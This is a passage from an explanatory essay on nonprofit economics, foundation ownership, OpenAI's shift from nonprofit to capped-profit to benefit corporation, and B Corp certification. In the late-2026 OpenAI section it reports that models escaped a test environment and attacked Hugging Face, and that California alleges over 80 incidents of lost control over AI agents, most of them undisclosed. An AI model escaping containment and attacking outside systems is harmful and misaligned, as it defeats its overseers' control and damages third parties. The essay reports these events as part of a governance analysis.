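In later work with Thomsen, quoted by Hwang and Lund, Hansmann accepted that reassuring customers had little to do with these foundations. He kept the idea of contract failure but applied it to the founder, who cannot write a contract that keeps his company running as he wants after his death, but can create a foundation to carry out his wishes. This explains why founders create foundations, but not why the companies then do so well.

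Hansmann and Thomsen compared 110 Danish foundation-owned firms with one another. They built an index of how strongly each foundation's structure led its directors to see decisions as an owner would, and companies whose foundations scored higher performed better. These directors may have been less likely to fall under the influence of the company's managers, or they may have identified with their role as the founder's stand-ins. Hansmann and Thomsen think only the second explanation could account for why foundation-owned companies do so well in general, though they cannot separate the two with their data.

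The result supports Hwang and Lund only in part. It suggests that people can work hard for a goal without a share in the profits. But the index measures attention to the company's performance, especially its profitability, while Hwang and Lund emphasize purposes other than profit. Under the charter of the Hempel Foundation, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, the foundation's first purpose is to continue and develop the company, and it gives to charity out of what remains.

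*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned firms last longer than others. It estimated that they have a 30 percent chance of surviving past age 40, against 10 percent for other firms. This comparison overstates the benefit of foundation ownership, because founders usually transfer companies to a foundation after they have already succeeded, often about 30 years after starting them. The difference was still large among firms that had reached age 30. By age 60, 30 percent of the foundation-owned firms were gone, compared with 80 percent of the rest.

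But "gone" here includes firms that another company bought. Many foundations' charters forbid them to give up majority ownership, so that rule may explain some of the difference. Foundation-owned firms were no less likely than family-owned firms to close or be sold. Thomsen and colleagues add that founders with a long-term outlook may be more likely to choose foundations.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) matched listed companies under foundation control with others of similar size in the same industry, using data from more than 40 countries for 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies did at least as well on profitability and market value. They did particularly well in industries where outsiders know much less than the company, such as life sciences.

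Contract failure predicts that last result, since patients and doctors cannot fully judge a drug. But the life sciences also have long research programs, so the view that such businesses suit owners who are willing to wait for returns also predicts it. Schröder and Thomsen claim only that companies whose founders choose foundation ownership seem to compete well, not that foundations make companies better. Several such foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, helped fund their research.

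Foundation control also has drawbacks. When the Hershey trust considered selling its controlling stake in the early 2000s, the company's share price rose by 25 percent in a day. Part of the rise was presumably the usual takeover premium, but investors evidently thought the company would be worth more without the trust. Foundation ownership may also work badly when it is forced on a firm. Hwang and Lund mention 17 savings associations that became foundation-owned companies after 1988, of which only six survived to 2009. They suggest that a purpose motivates staff only if the staff have chosen it, though the financial crisis shortly before 2009 probably also contributed to the failures.

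The law explains much of where foundation-owned companies are found. Foundations commonly owned American businesses until 1969, when Congress in effect barred private foundations from holding more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares. In Denmark, founders could avoid inheritance and capital gains taxes by giving their shares to a foundation, though the companies then paid the same taxes as their rivals. Taxes can help explain why Danish founders set up foundations, but not why the companies went on to do well.

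### What each theory explains

The table compares the theories against the facts in this and earlier sections. It leaves out market segmentation, which explains why quality might differ between nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes but not why anyone would start a nonprofit one.

| Theory | Facts it explains | Facts it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Contract failure for donors | Profit-seeking relief charities are almost unheard of | Many nonprofits live mainly on sales |
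| Contract failure for customers | Nonprofit nursing homes do better for residents without family to monitor care | Few customers know a provider's legal form, and few garages are nonprofit |
| Unmet demand for public goods | Private schooling is more common in religiously diverse countries | Nonprofits sell nursing care and day care to the people who use them |
| Tax exemption and subsidy | Nonprofit shares differ between states, and between Australian and Canadian childcare | Charitable nonprofits existed before the income tax |
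| Founders who care about the service | Nonprofits cluster in fields with an aura of virtue, and for-profits supply much of the growth | Foundations own makers of beer and car parts |
| Workers who want their effort to reach customers | Nonprofit employees do more unpaid overtime, even where customers ignore legal form | Foundation-owned firms do well in trades with no caring mission |
| Control by customers or donors | Credit unions and Civica serve the people who run or fund them | Most hospital patients and nursing home residents have no control |
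| Slow exit | Nonprofit hospitals rarely close | Somebody had to found them, and poor nonprofit nursing homes left when information improved |
| Purpose in place of shareholders | Foundation-owned firms compete well without owners who profit | Most makers of similar goods still have ordinary shareholders |

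## Weak enforcement and the option to convert

In the running example, a nonprofit founder serves her customers honestly because a dollar of surplus is worth only 50 cents to her. That value is low because the law stops her from taking the surplus as cash, and she expects the law to keep applying to her. If she can get around the limit, or escape it later, each dollar is worth more to her, and she cuts corners once it is worth more than 60 cents.

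### How surplus leaves a nonprofit

The easiest way to take money out of a nonprofit is through pay, because a friendly board can usually make a large salary look reasonable by citing a better-paid director elsewhere.

Contracts with related companies are harder to spot. Suppose the director of a nursing home owns its building through a separate company, and the home pays her $15,000 a month for space that would rent for $10,000 on the open market. The home distributes no profit, but she receives $60,000 a year more than the market rent. Such a deal is legal if the price is fair, so a regulator who objects has to show what a fair rent would be. That is easier than finding out how the home treats its residents at night, but it still requires someone to investigate.

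Customers and donors usually can't sue to enforce the duties of a nonprofit's board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that typically only directors and the state attorney general may do so. Because the directors may have approved a disputed contract themselves, enforcement is left to the attorney general and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS can tax insiders who take too much or revoke the organization's tax exemption.

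State charity regulators and the IRS have few staff to oversee nonprofits. Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, counted about 355 full-time staff in state charity offices, for a sector of more than a million organizations. The Government Accountability Office reported that the IRS examined about 0.7 percent of exempt organizations in 2013.

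*Trust, Repute and the Role of Non-Profit Enterprise* (1997), by Andreas Ortmann and Mark Schlesinger, makes weak enforcement a central objection to contract failure theory. Customers have reason to trust a nonprofit only if the limit on profit changes what its managers want and profit seekers cannot operate under the nonprofit label. The theory assumes both conditions hold, but both depend on enforcement.

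Under federal law, an insider who takes an excessive benefit from a charity must return it and pay a 25 percent tax on it, so each diverted dollar costs her $1.25 if the IRS catches her. At a 0.7 percent chance of an examination, the expected cost is less than one cent. The impostor in the example, who could turn 90 percent of the surplus into private gain, would still keep about 89 cents on the dollar. To bring that down to 60 cents, the chance of catching her would have to be 24 percent. Regulators do better than random selection because they choose suspicious cases and hear from unhappy employees and journalists, but to reach 24 percent they would have to catch her more than thirty times as often as random selection would.

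Weak enforcement doesn't mean that most nonprofits cheat. Chou found that nonprofit nursing homes gave better care to residents whom nobody visited than for-profit homes did. Enforcement was roughly this weak there too, so fear of regulators is unlikely to be the reason. Boards that watch the spending may be part of it, and so may managers who never wanted the money. The weaker enforcement is, the more the good record of nonprofits has to depend on the kind of people who run them.

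### Conversion

A founder who obeys the limit may still hope to escape it lawfully by converting the firm to a for-profit. American law lets a charity sell its business, but the assets must stay devoted to charitable purposes. The new owners therefore have to pay what the business is worth, and the money goes to the old charity or a new one. When Blue Cross of California, a health insurer, became a for-profit company in the 1990s, the state obtained more than $3 billion for two new health foundations.

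Much then depends on the valuation. A nonprofit has no share price, so financial advisers estimate its worth from expected earnings or from the sale prices of similar businesses. Its own managers know the most about its worth, but they may be about to receive shares in the new company and would then gain from a low estimate.

The prospect of conversion affects how the founder behaves long before it happens. Suppose she saves her surplus, and with probability p she will later convert and take it at full cash value. If she does not convert, she spends it on perks worth half as much. A dollar of surplus is then worth 0.5(1 − p) + p, or 0.5 + 0.5p. Cutting corners saves 20, which is worth 10 + 10p to her, and she values the harm to her conscience or reputation at 12. She therefore breaks her promise once p exceeds 20 percent.

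| Chance of conversion | Value of a dollar of surplus | Gain from cutting corners | What she does | What she nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 cents | 10 | Serves honestly | 20 |
| 10% | 55 cents | 11 | Serves honestly | 22 |
| 20% | 60 cents | 12 | Just stays honest | 24 |
| 30% | 65 cents | 13 | Cuts corners | 1 |
| 100% | $1.00 | 20 | Cuts corners | 8 |

A small chance of conversion makes the nonprofit form more attractive to her, because she keeps her customers' trust and may also get the cash. If the chance is above 20 percent, customers who understand her position pay only 60, and she would have done better to start an ordinary business. She would therefore like to promise that she will probably never convert, but customers can't check that promise either.

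Regulators can repair much of the damage without blocking conversions. If they make the entrepreneur leave 40 percent of the surplus with a charity when she converts, she keeps the other 60 percent and stays honest even if conversion is certain. If they undervalue the business so that she leaves only 20 percent, she breaks her promise if the chance of conversion is above one third.

In practice, the chance of conversion rises as the business becomes more valuable, because its managers and backers can gain more by converting it, so success weakens the nonprofit's promise. OpenAI is the largest test of this so far.

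### OpenAI from nonprofit to capped profit

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has changed its form twice. The table shows what happened to each limit.

| Date | Payouts to investors and staff | Control by the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Banned | Complete |
| 2019 | Loosened: allowed up to a cap | Kept |
| November 2023 | No change | Kept on paper, weaker in practice |
| October 2025 | Cap dropped | Kept over board seats and safety, loosened elsewhere |

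OpenAI began as a donative nonprofit. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 and together pledged $1 billion, according to *Public Benefit and Private Profit* by the tax scholar Darryll Jones. It won tax exemption the next year with a statement of purpose that described its research as "unconstrained by the need to generate financial return". Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Donors like him were paying for a public benefit that they could not easily measure, which is the case contract failure theory explains best.

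By 2019 the founders had concluded that donations would not be enough. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal structure properly balanced raising capital with serving the mission. It created a company, under the nonprofit's control, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit.

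OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch calculated that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. Until then, each additional dollar of profit was worth as much to investors as in any other company, so the cap did not weaken their incentive to seek profit unless OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. In that case, most of the money would go to the nonprofit.

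The arrangement was legal because American tax law has allowed charities to form joint ventures with investors since 1998, as long as the charity's purpose comes first. Darryll Jones concludes that in practice the law sets no limit on how much profit the investors may take. So from 2019, OpenAI's promise depended mainly on who controlled the company.

### The board dispute and "amoral drift"

The nonprofit's board used that control when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. The staff revolt brought him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left. No legal limit had changed, but it was now clear that the board could not use its main power against the wishes of the staff and Microsoft.

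*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers an explanation based on "amoral drift", a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined for the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a clean company and raise its profits by making it dirty. Each shareholder might prefer it to stay clean, but one vote hardly affects the outcome, so each accepts the higher price. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore make the company dirty before a bidder can.

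The chapter argues that OpenAI, which had no such shareholders, was instead exposed to "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers whom a company cannot do without and who also hold a large stake in its future profits. Employees were about to sell shares when the board acted, and investors began pulling out and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. The sale eventually closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft supplied both capital and computing power, and it promised jobs to any OpenAI staff who left. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work.

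This shows a gap in contract failure theory as well as in OpenAI's charter. The limit on profit is supposed to separate power from financial gain, but a charter can assign only formal power. People who can ruin an organization by leaving have informal power over it, and at OpenAI they also held equity.

The chapter describes its account of what happened as speculative, and the staff may have been defending the mission, as Hwang and Lund think. Either way, a board whose employees and main supplier hold equity will find it very hard to make a decision that destroys its value, even if the mission requires it.

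### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its company into a benefit corporation (a for-profit whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit) and end the nonprofit's oversight of it. Investors in two funding rounds reportedly had the right to reclaim tens of billions of dollars if the company did not end the nonprofit's control in time.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case were all of humanity. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to study the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. More than fifty organizations asked him to halt the conversion until he had determined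 the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that amount to independent charities, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.

Under pressure from both states, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It still planned to remove the profit caps, which Altman wrote had made sense when it looked as if one developer might dominate. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying fully with its legal obligations. MLex (2025) reported that in September, after several young people who had used ChatGPT died, Bonta and Jennings told the board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this requirement.

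Neither objected to the final plan, which took effect on October 28, 2025. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares that give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not the interests of shareholders.
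- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission, and must pay for any experts the state hires to review it.

The last term, which requires notice, partly makes up for the attorney general's shortage of staff, but it doesn't grant a veto. The nonprofit's board may also give up the Class N shares, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". On other decisions, the company's directors may now balance the mission against profit, whereas at least one of the earlier partnership agreements required them to put the mission first.

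The nonprofit survived, so this was not a conversion in the strict sense. But it exchanged its claim to profits above the caps for shares, which raised the same question of price. It received about 26 percent of the company, and Microsoft received 27 percent. Bret Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion and said it would receive more shares if the company's value rose far enough.

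Whether that was fair depends on how likely OpenAI was to exceed the caps. In most futures it wouldn't, and the claim the nonprofit gave up would have paid little, but in a few the claim would have paid more than any charity has ever owned. An adviser who thinks such success has a 10 percent chance will value that part of the claim at ten times as much as one who thinks it has a 1 percent chance, and no comparable sales exist to show who is right. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit previously owned most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, and compares the deal to a mugging in which the mugger settles for half your money. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, says that the nonprofit remains in control and now has a direct route to major resources.

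The disagreement is partly about what OpenAI promised in 2015. If it promised that nobody would get rich from its work, it broke that promise in 2019 and dropped what remained of it in 2025. If it promised to pursue a mission by whatever means worked, raising capital may have been the only way to keep that promise. Darryll Jones observes that donors had become harder to find because people who might have given to OpenAI could invest in its competitors. But even if OpenAI had a good reason to remove the ban on payouts, donors who gave because of the ban lost the protection they had relied on.

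### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Bonta's office declined to join Musk, who owned a rival AI company by then. The office said it did not see how the suit served the state's public interest, as Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

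So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke a commitment to its donors, but the outcome suggests that donor lawsuits protect poorly against gradual change. Musk had three years to sue, while OpenAI loosened its limits over more than six, from 2019 to 2025. A donor may have little to complain about at the first small step, and may have run out of time to sue once the whole change is visible.

### OpenAI in late 2026

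In June 2026, OpenAI said that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing but had not decided when to proceed, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. The foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still appoint the company's board through the Class N shares, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. That would leave a pure control constraint, because the foundation would still choose the board but have nothing to gain from the profits.

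The foundation's directors exercise that power, and nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment of the first year. It also reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own equity. The arrangement resembles the one between the nursing home and its landlord, but is much larger. The price may be fair, but if it is too high, the foundation loses part of the value of its shares to insiders.

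There is some evidence that the foundation's power over safety is real. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony counts against the claim in Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) that leading AI companies settle every conflict between mission and money in favor of money, whatever their legal form. But it is weak evidence, since OpenAI has not said how long the delays were or what they cost.

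The safety committee can act only on what it knows. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The coalition Not For Private Gain reports that in June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee. The coalition also found no sign that the foundation employed anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company.

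On November 16 California sued both OpenAI and its foundation. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards.

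The suit relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business. Bonta had agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for regular meetings, timely information and special duties on safety, yet a year later his office was pursuing OpenAI much as it would a company that had made no such commitments. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court could count many more. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the violations.

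The foundation has become the largest American charity by assets. It held about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The grants were tiny relative to the assets, but the foundation had received its shares only two months before the year ended. OpenAI's defenders can fairly say that a pure nonprofit would never have had that much to give. But almost all of the foundation's wealth is a stake in the company it is supposed to restrain, so it would lose money by holding back a profitable model.

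### Making a commitment hard to undo

The surest protection is a rule that the people it binds cannot repeal. Many Danish foundations have such a rule, but OpenAI's foundation can give up its control by a vote of its board. Most of the board's members also serve the company.

A rule also needs someone outside who is able and willing to sue to enforce it. Anthropic, a rival developer, has given a trust the power to elect a majority of its board, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company and large enough groups of its stockholders can enforce the trust's terms. The chapter calls this curious, because stockholders might sue trustees who hurt the company but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let it do something unsafe and profitable. An attorney general doesn't have this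 conflict of interest, but has few staff and many other charities to watch.

A financial penalty can also discourage conversion. The chapter describes a proposal for cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, diluting everyone else's stake. In the running example, a penalty of 40 percent of the surplus on conversion would be enough to keep the founder honest. Unlike most donors, the lenders would have a reason to watch for a breach. But the debt contract would have to define abandoning the mission clearly enough for a court to enforce it, and OpenAI's gradual changes show how hard that would be.

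None of this would have stopped the staff revolt of 2023. To prevent such a revolt, the chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But it notes that whoever measures safety would have great influence over everyone's pay, and that shares vesting in three years will not make a researcher careful about a danger that may appear much later. Paying staff and suppliers in cash would remove the conflict, but young companies offer equity because they cannot afford to pay enough in cash.

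Each of these devices makes it harder to raise money, because investors will pay less for a company that can never switch to maximizing their returns. OpenAI said in 2019 that it needed billions of dollars, and in 2025 that it could not raise enough while investors' returns were capped. A developer that bound itself more tightly would need investors who accept those terms, or customers who will pay more because of them.

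## Benefit corporations and B Corp certification

A company that wants to be trusted can make a milder commitment than giving up its profits by becoming a benefit corporation, as OpenAI's operating company did in 2025, or by earning B Corp certification. People often confuse the two, but a benefit corporation is a legal form under state law, while B Corp certification is a private label from B Lab, a nonprofit founded in 2006. Penn State's *Benefit Corporations* notes that Patagonia and Kickstarter have both, but a benefit corporation does not need the label, and B Lab also certifies other kinds of company if they write a commitment to all their stakeholders into their governing documents.

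### What the law requires

More than 30 American states have benefit corporation laws, starting with Maryland in 2010. The two main versions are a model act promoted by B Lab and Delaware's own law. The table compares Delaware's *Public Benefit Corporations* law with Illinois's *Benefit Corporation Act*, which mostly follows the model act.

| | Delaware | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty | Balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit | Consider shareholders, workers, customers, the community and the environment, without having to put any of them first |
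| Who may sue | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less | The company, any shareholder or director, holders of 5% of a parent company, and anyone else the charter or bylaws name |
| Reporting | To shareholders, at least every two years, using standards the board chooses | Every year, using a standard from an independent organization |
| Vote needed to drop the form | Majority of the shares | Two thirds of each class of shares |

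The directors' duty is easy to satisfy. In Delaware, an informed director with no conflict of interest meets it unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of her decision. A board that favored shareholders in nearly every decision could probably pass that test.

Customers cannot enforce the duty either. Under both laws, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, and the attorney general does not have the role she has with nonprofits. Shareholders may sue, but they would be suing to make their own company less profitable. The model act's clause on lawsuits, reproduced in Prince's *B Lab Statutory Model*, rules out money damages from the company, as does Illinois law, so a shareholder who won could hope for little more than a court order. An Illinois company could improve on this by using its charter to give a customers' association the right to sue.

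Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote to drop public benefit corporation status. The state lowered the requirement to a simple majority, both for adopting the status and for dropping it (Skadden, *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations*, 2020). This makes the status more attractive to founders who are unsure about it, but a founder with 51 percent of the votes can now end the commitment alone.

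Customers may not know the commitment exists. A Delaware company does not have to put "public benefit corporation" or "PBC" in its name, and the notices the law requires go to shareholders.

### What B Lab certifies

Until recently, a company qualified for the B Corp label by scoring at least 80 out of 200 points on B Lab's assessment, and had to recertify every three years. According to Linklaters' *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes*, no single area had a minimum score. A company with a poor environmental record could make up for it by treating its staff well.

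B Lab ended this in April 2025. According to Pioneers Post's *B Corp launches new standards as ‘complete reimagining’ of certification of businesses* (2025), companies must now meet requirements on each of seven topics:

- purpose and governance
- climate
- human rights
- fair work
- environmental stewardship
- diversity and inclusion
- government affairs and collective action

B Lab also bars companies that get 1 percent or more of their revenue from activities such as tobacco, weapons, gambling or fossil fuel production. Certification now runs on a five-year cycle, and *Navigating the New B Corp Standards and What to do next* explains that companies must meet further requirements in years three and five. Outside auditors check whether they comply.

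None of the seven topics, as B Lab describes them, covers the quality of what a company sells. A certified nursing home would have met standards on wages and emissions, but families would learn little from the label about whether anyone makes the evening round. The label is more useful to a shopper who wants to know how a company treats its workers or the forests it buys from. She cannot check this herself, and she pays partly to benefit other people, much as a donor to CARE does.

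### Trust without a limit on profit

Neither benefit corporation status nor B Corp certification includes a nondistribution constraint. A benefit corporation may pay its shareholders as much as any other company, and B Lab's seven topics do not include a cap on dividends. The founder in the running example would be as tempted to cut corners under either one as before, so buyers could not trust her on the grounds that her incentives are soft. They would need another reason, such as an audit that might catch her, a reputation she would hate to lose, or evidence that only honest founders apply.

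Like the threat of a lawsuit, an audit can deter a seller from cheating even if it would usually miss the cheating, as long as getting caught would cost her enough in later sales. But the auditors have to check the things she is tempted to skimp on.

B Corp certification separates honest companies from cheats only if its requirements are cheaper for honest companies to meet, for example because they already pay decent wages, or if auditors turn the cheats away. *The Impact of B Corp Certification on Growth* (Paelman, Van Cauwenberge and Vander Bauwhede, 2021) argues that certification is credible because it is costly enough to deter insincere companies, but cost alone is not enough. Suppose the label raises the price a founder can charge from 60 to 100. An honest founder and one who plans to cheat both gain 40, so a fee or paperwork that deters the cheat deters the honest founder too. The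 old scoring was weak at separating the two because a company could collect its points wherever they were cheapest.

The legal form involves even less screening. Nobody audits a company before it becomes a benefit corporation, and the company writes its own reports afterward. In Illinois, the company must measure itself against an independent standard, and a designated director must give an opinion on whether it kept to its purpose.

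### Whether shoppers respond to the label

B Lab Europe's *2024 European Brand Awareness Study* (2025) reports that more Europeans now recognize the B Corp label, especially younger ones. But people can recognize the label without knowing what it means. In *Big Business Returns on B Corp*, Sigurdsson, Larsen and colleagues asked American grocery shoppers who had just seen the label how well they understood it. Their average answer was 2.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.99 among shoppers who had seen a label the researchers had made up.

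The same experiment tested whether the label affects what people want to buy. The researchers randomly assigned 301 shoppers to see pictures of ten fish fillets with the B Corp label, the invented label or no label, and asked how likely they would be to buy each one, from 0 to 100. The averages were 50.9 with the B Corp label, 47.7 with the invented one and 50.1 with none, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The products were otherwise identical, so the design separates the effect of the label from that of the kind of company that seeks it. The estimate rules out an increase of more than about 5.5 points.

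People respond more to the B Corp label when someone explains it to them. Boe-Lillegraven and Demmers (2025), in *Leveling up on labels*, had 300 Americans choose between shampoos, some of them after reading what each label meant. One label, "Eco Sustainable Business", represented the claims companies make about themselves without any outside check. The estimates imply that about 70 percent of people would pick a shampoo with this label over the same shampoo with the B Corp label when nobody had explained the labels, but that about two thirds would pick the B Corp shampoo after an explanation.

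This seriously weakens the label as a signal. If most shoppers have not read an explanation of it, a company can gain more by printing a green slogan on the bottle than by submitting to an audit. The slogan is also cheaper. Sigurdsson and colleagues put B Lab's yearly fee at between $2,000 and more than $50,000, depending on sales.

In a second experiment, Boe-Lillegraven and Demmers added prices. Another 300 Americans read what the labels meant, then chose between sunscreens costing $7.99 to $13.99. They report that people who wanted an environmentally responsible sunscreen for the summer would pay $1.50 more for the B Corp label, but this seems to rest on a unit error. The calculation divides the label's effect by the average effect of three price increases, of $2, $4 and $6, as if that average were the effect of a $1 increase. In the underlying estimates, the label offsets almost exactly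 the whole increase from $7.99 to $13.99, which implies a premium of about $6.

A premium of 75 percent is too large to expect in a real shop, because participants in the experiment weren't spending money and had just read that the label meant a strong commitment to sustainability. The experiment does show that people value the label when they understand it. But they valued a "Reef Safe" label more, especially when told to imagine buying sunscreen for a snorkeling trip. For a buyer with a specific worry, a label for the whole company is a poor substitute for assurance about the product.

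### Sales and profits after certification

Sales records show real rather than hypothetical spending, but the effect of the label is harder to isolate in them because companies choose whether to certify. B Lab Europe has compared the growth of European B Corps with that of the whole economy. That comparison cannot isolate the label's effect, because B Corps are typically young and small, and such companies tend to grow faster than the economy anyway.

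Paelman and colleagues used a much better method, pairing each of 129 European companies certified between 2013 and 2018 with an uncertified company of similar size, age and debt in the same country and industry. They then compared the change in each company's sales growth after certification with the change in its partner's. Growth in the certified companies rose relative to their partners, and the effect became larger over the following years. Before certification, the two groups' trends had not differed significantly.

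This design removes any lasting advantage of being a company with a social purpose, but not one that begins around the time of certification. For example, a company may apply for certification just as it hires a marketing director or prepares to enter a new market. Paelman and colleagues also dropped companies from the data once they lost their certification. If the companies that gained least from the label gave it up, the effect would seem to grow over time even if it did not grow for any company.

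Other studies had different results. Parker and colleagues found that small and young companies grew more slowly in the year after certification, and suggested that the assessment had distracted them from their business. Podrecca, Cantele and Orzes (2026) reviewed the research in *The Role of B Corp Certification in Uncertain Times* and found it inconclusive on sales and on whether customers think better of certified companies. They list five studies that found no significant effect on profitability and one that suggested a negative effect.

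The findings on profit matter because a premium for trust should raise profit. Faster sales growth without higher profit could mean that certified companies sell more at ordinary prices. It could also mean that customers do pay more and that the companies spend the extra money on wages and suppliers, as they promised.

Podrecca and colleagues' own study is more favorable. It started with 91 Italian B Corps and found that they did better financially during the COVID-19 pandemic than similar uncertified companies. But it didn't measure what changed when companies earned the label, so the results may reflect the kind of company that certifies. Companies that had earned the label within a year of their founding benefited most, but their founders presumably cared most from the start, which again makes it hard to attribute the benefit to the label.

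Workers and lenders may respond to certification more than shoppers do. The same review links it to better recruitment and retention and perhaps to easier credit, though one study found no effect on stock market returns. Employees may work harder for a company they trust, as Francois argued about nonprofits, but they can see for themselves how the company behaves, so they need certification less than customers do.

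### Companies that left, and the charge of greenwashing

Etsy, the online marketplace, gave up its B Corp certification in 2017 rather than become a benefit corporation, as B Lab's rules required. The soap company Dr. Bronner's dropped its certification in 2025 because it objected to sharing a logo with large multinationals. Small companies are more likely than large ones to give up certification, according to research that Podrecca and colleagues cite, perhaps because certifying is a greater burden for them.

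Dr. Bronner's complaint is a form of the greenwashing charge, that companies use the label to seem better than they are. The Grocer's *Can B Corp's updated standards address credibility concerns* presents the new standards as partly an attempt to answer such accusations. B Lab denies that it changed its standards to suit multinationals. It says that large companies have a big effect on the world and need to take part, and that they must answer more questions and meet stricter requirements than small ones.

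Ending cumulative scoring answers part of the charge well, since a company can no longer hide a bad record in one area behind a good one in another. But it also gives companies less reason to exceed the minimum. B Lab used to publish scores, so a customer could tell a company with 150 points from one with 81. Now a company that does far more than the minimum gets the same label as one that barely passes, and B Lab decided against a separate category for those that exceed the standard. Similarly, a childcare center gains little from improving if parents can't tell good care from mediocre.

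### Who might pay more

Shoppers are most likely to pay a premium for the B Corp label if they care how a company treats others and have learned what the label means. Smith School of Business' *Does B Corp Certification Motivate Customers* quotes the management researcher Juan Francisco Chavez Ramirez, who thinks the label appeals to customers wary of exaggerated claims because it simplifies their decisions. His explanation is plausible, but the experiments suggest many shoppers are not wary enough to prefer an audited label to an invented one. None of these studies observed people paying a higher price with their own money.

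All of this evidence concerns the B Corp label. Benefit corporation status comes with no audit and no logo on the package, so there is little reason to expect ordinary customers to pay extra for it. A large business customer might read a supplier's charter before signing a contract, but if the supplier is a Delaware benefit corporation, only shareholders can enforce the promise in that charter, and a majority of them can repeal it.

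## Whether AI customers reward developers for a constrained form

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a Delaware benefit corporation, so its customers cannot enforce its public commitments either. But it has gone further than the law requires by letting people with no stake in its profits choose most of its board. If contract failure affects AI customers the way it is supposed to affect nursing home customers, those who cannot check a developer's safety claims should prefer such a company or pay it more.

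### Which safety claims matter to customers

Developers use the word "safety" for several different promises. A customer has a selfish reason to pay for one of these promises only if breaking it would hurt her, and she needs to trust the developer only if nobody can easily check whether the promise is kept.

| Promise | Who suffers most if it fails | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets ordinary tasks right | The customer | The customer, by trying it |
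| The developer does not misuse or leak confidential data | The customer and the people the data describe | Auditors, in part |
| The model's work has no hidden flaws, such as a security hole in a program | The customer and her own users | Experts, often only after something goes wrong |
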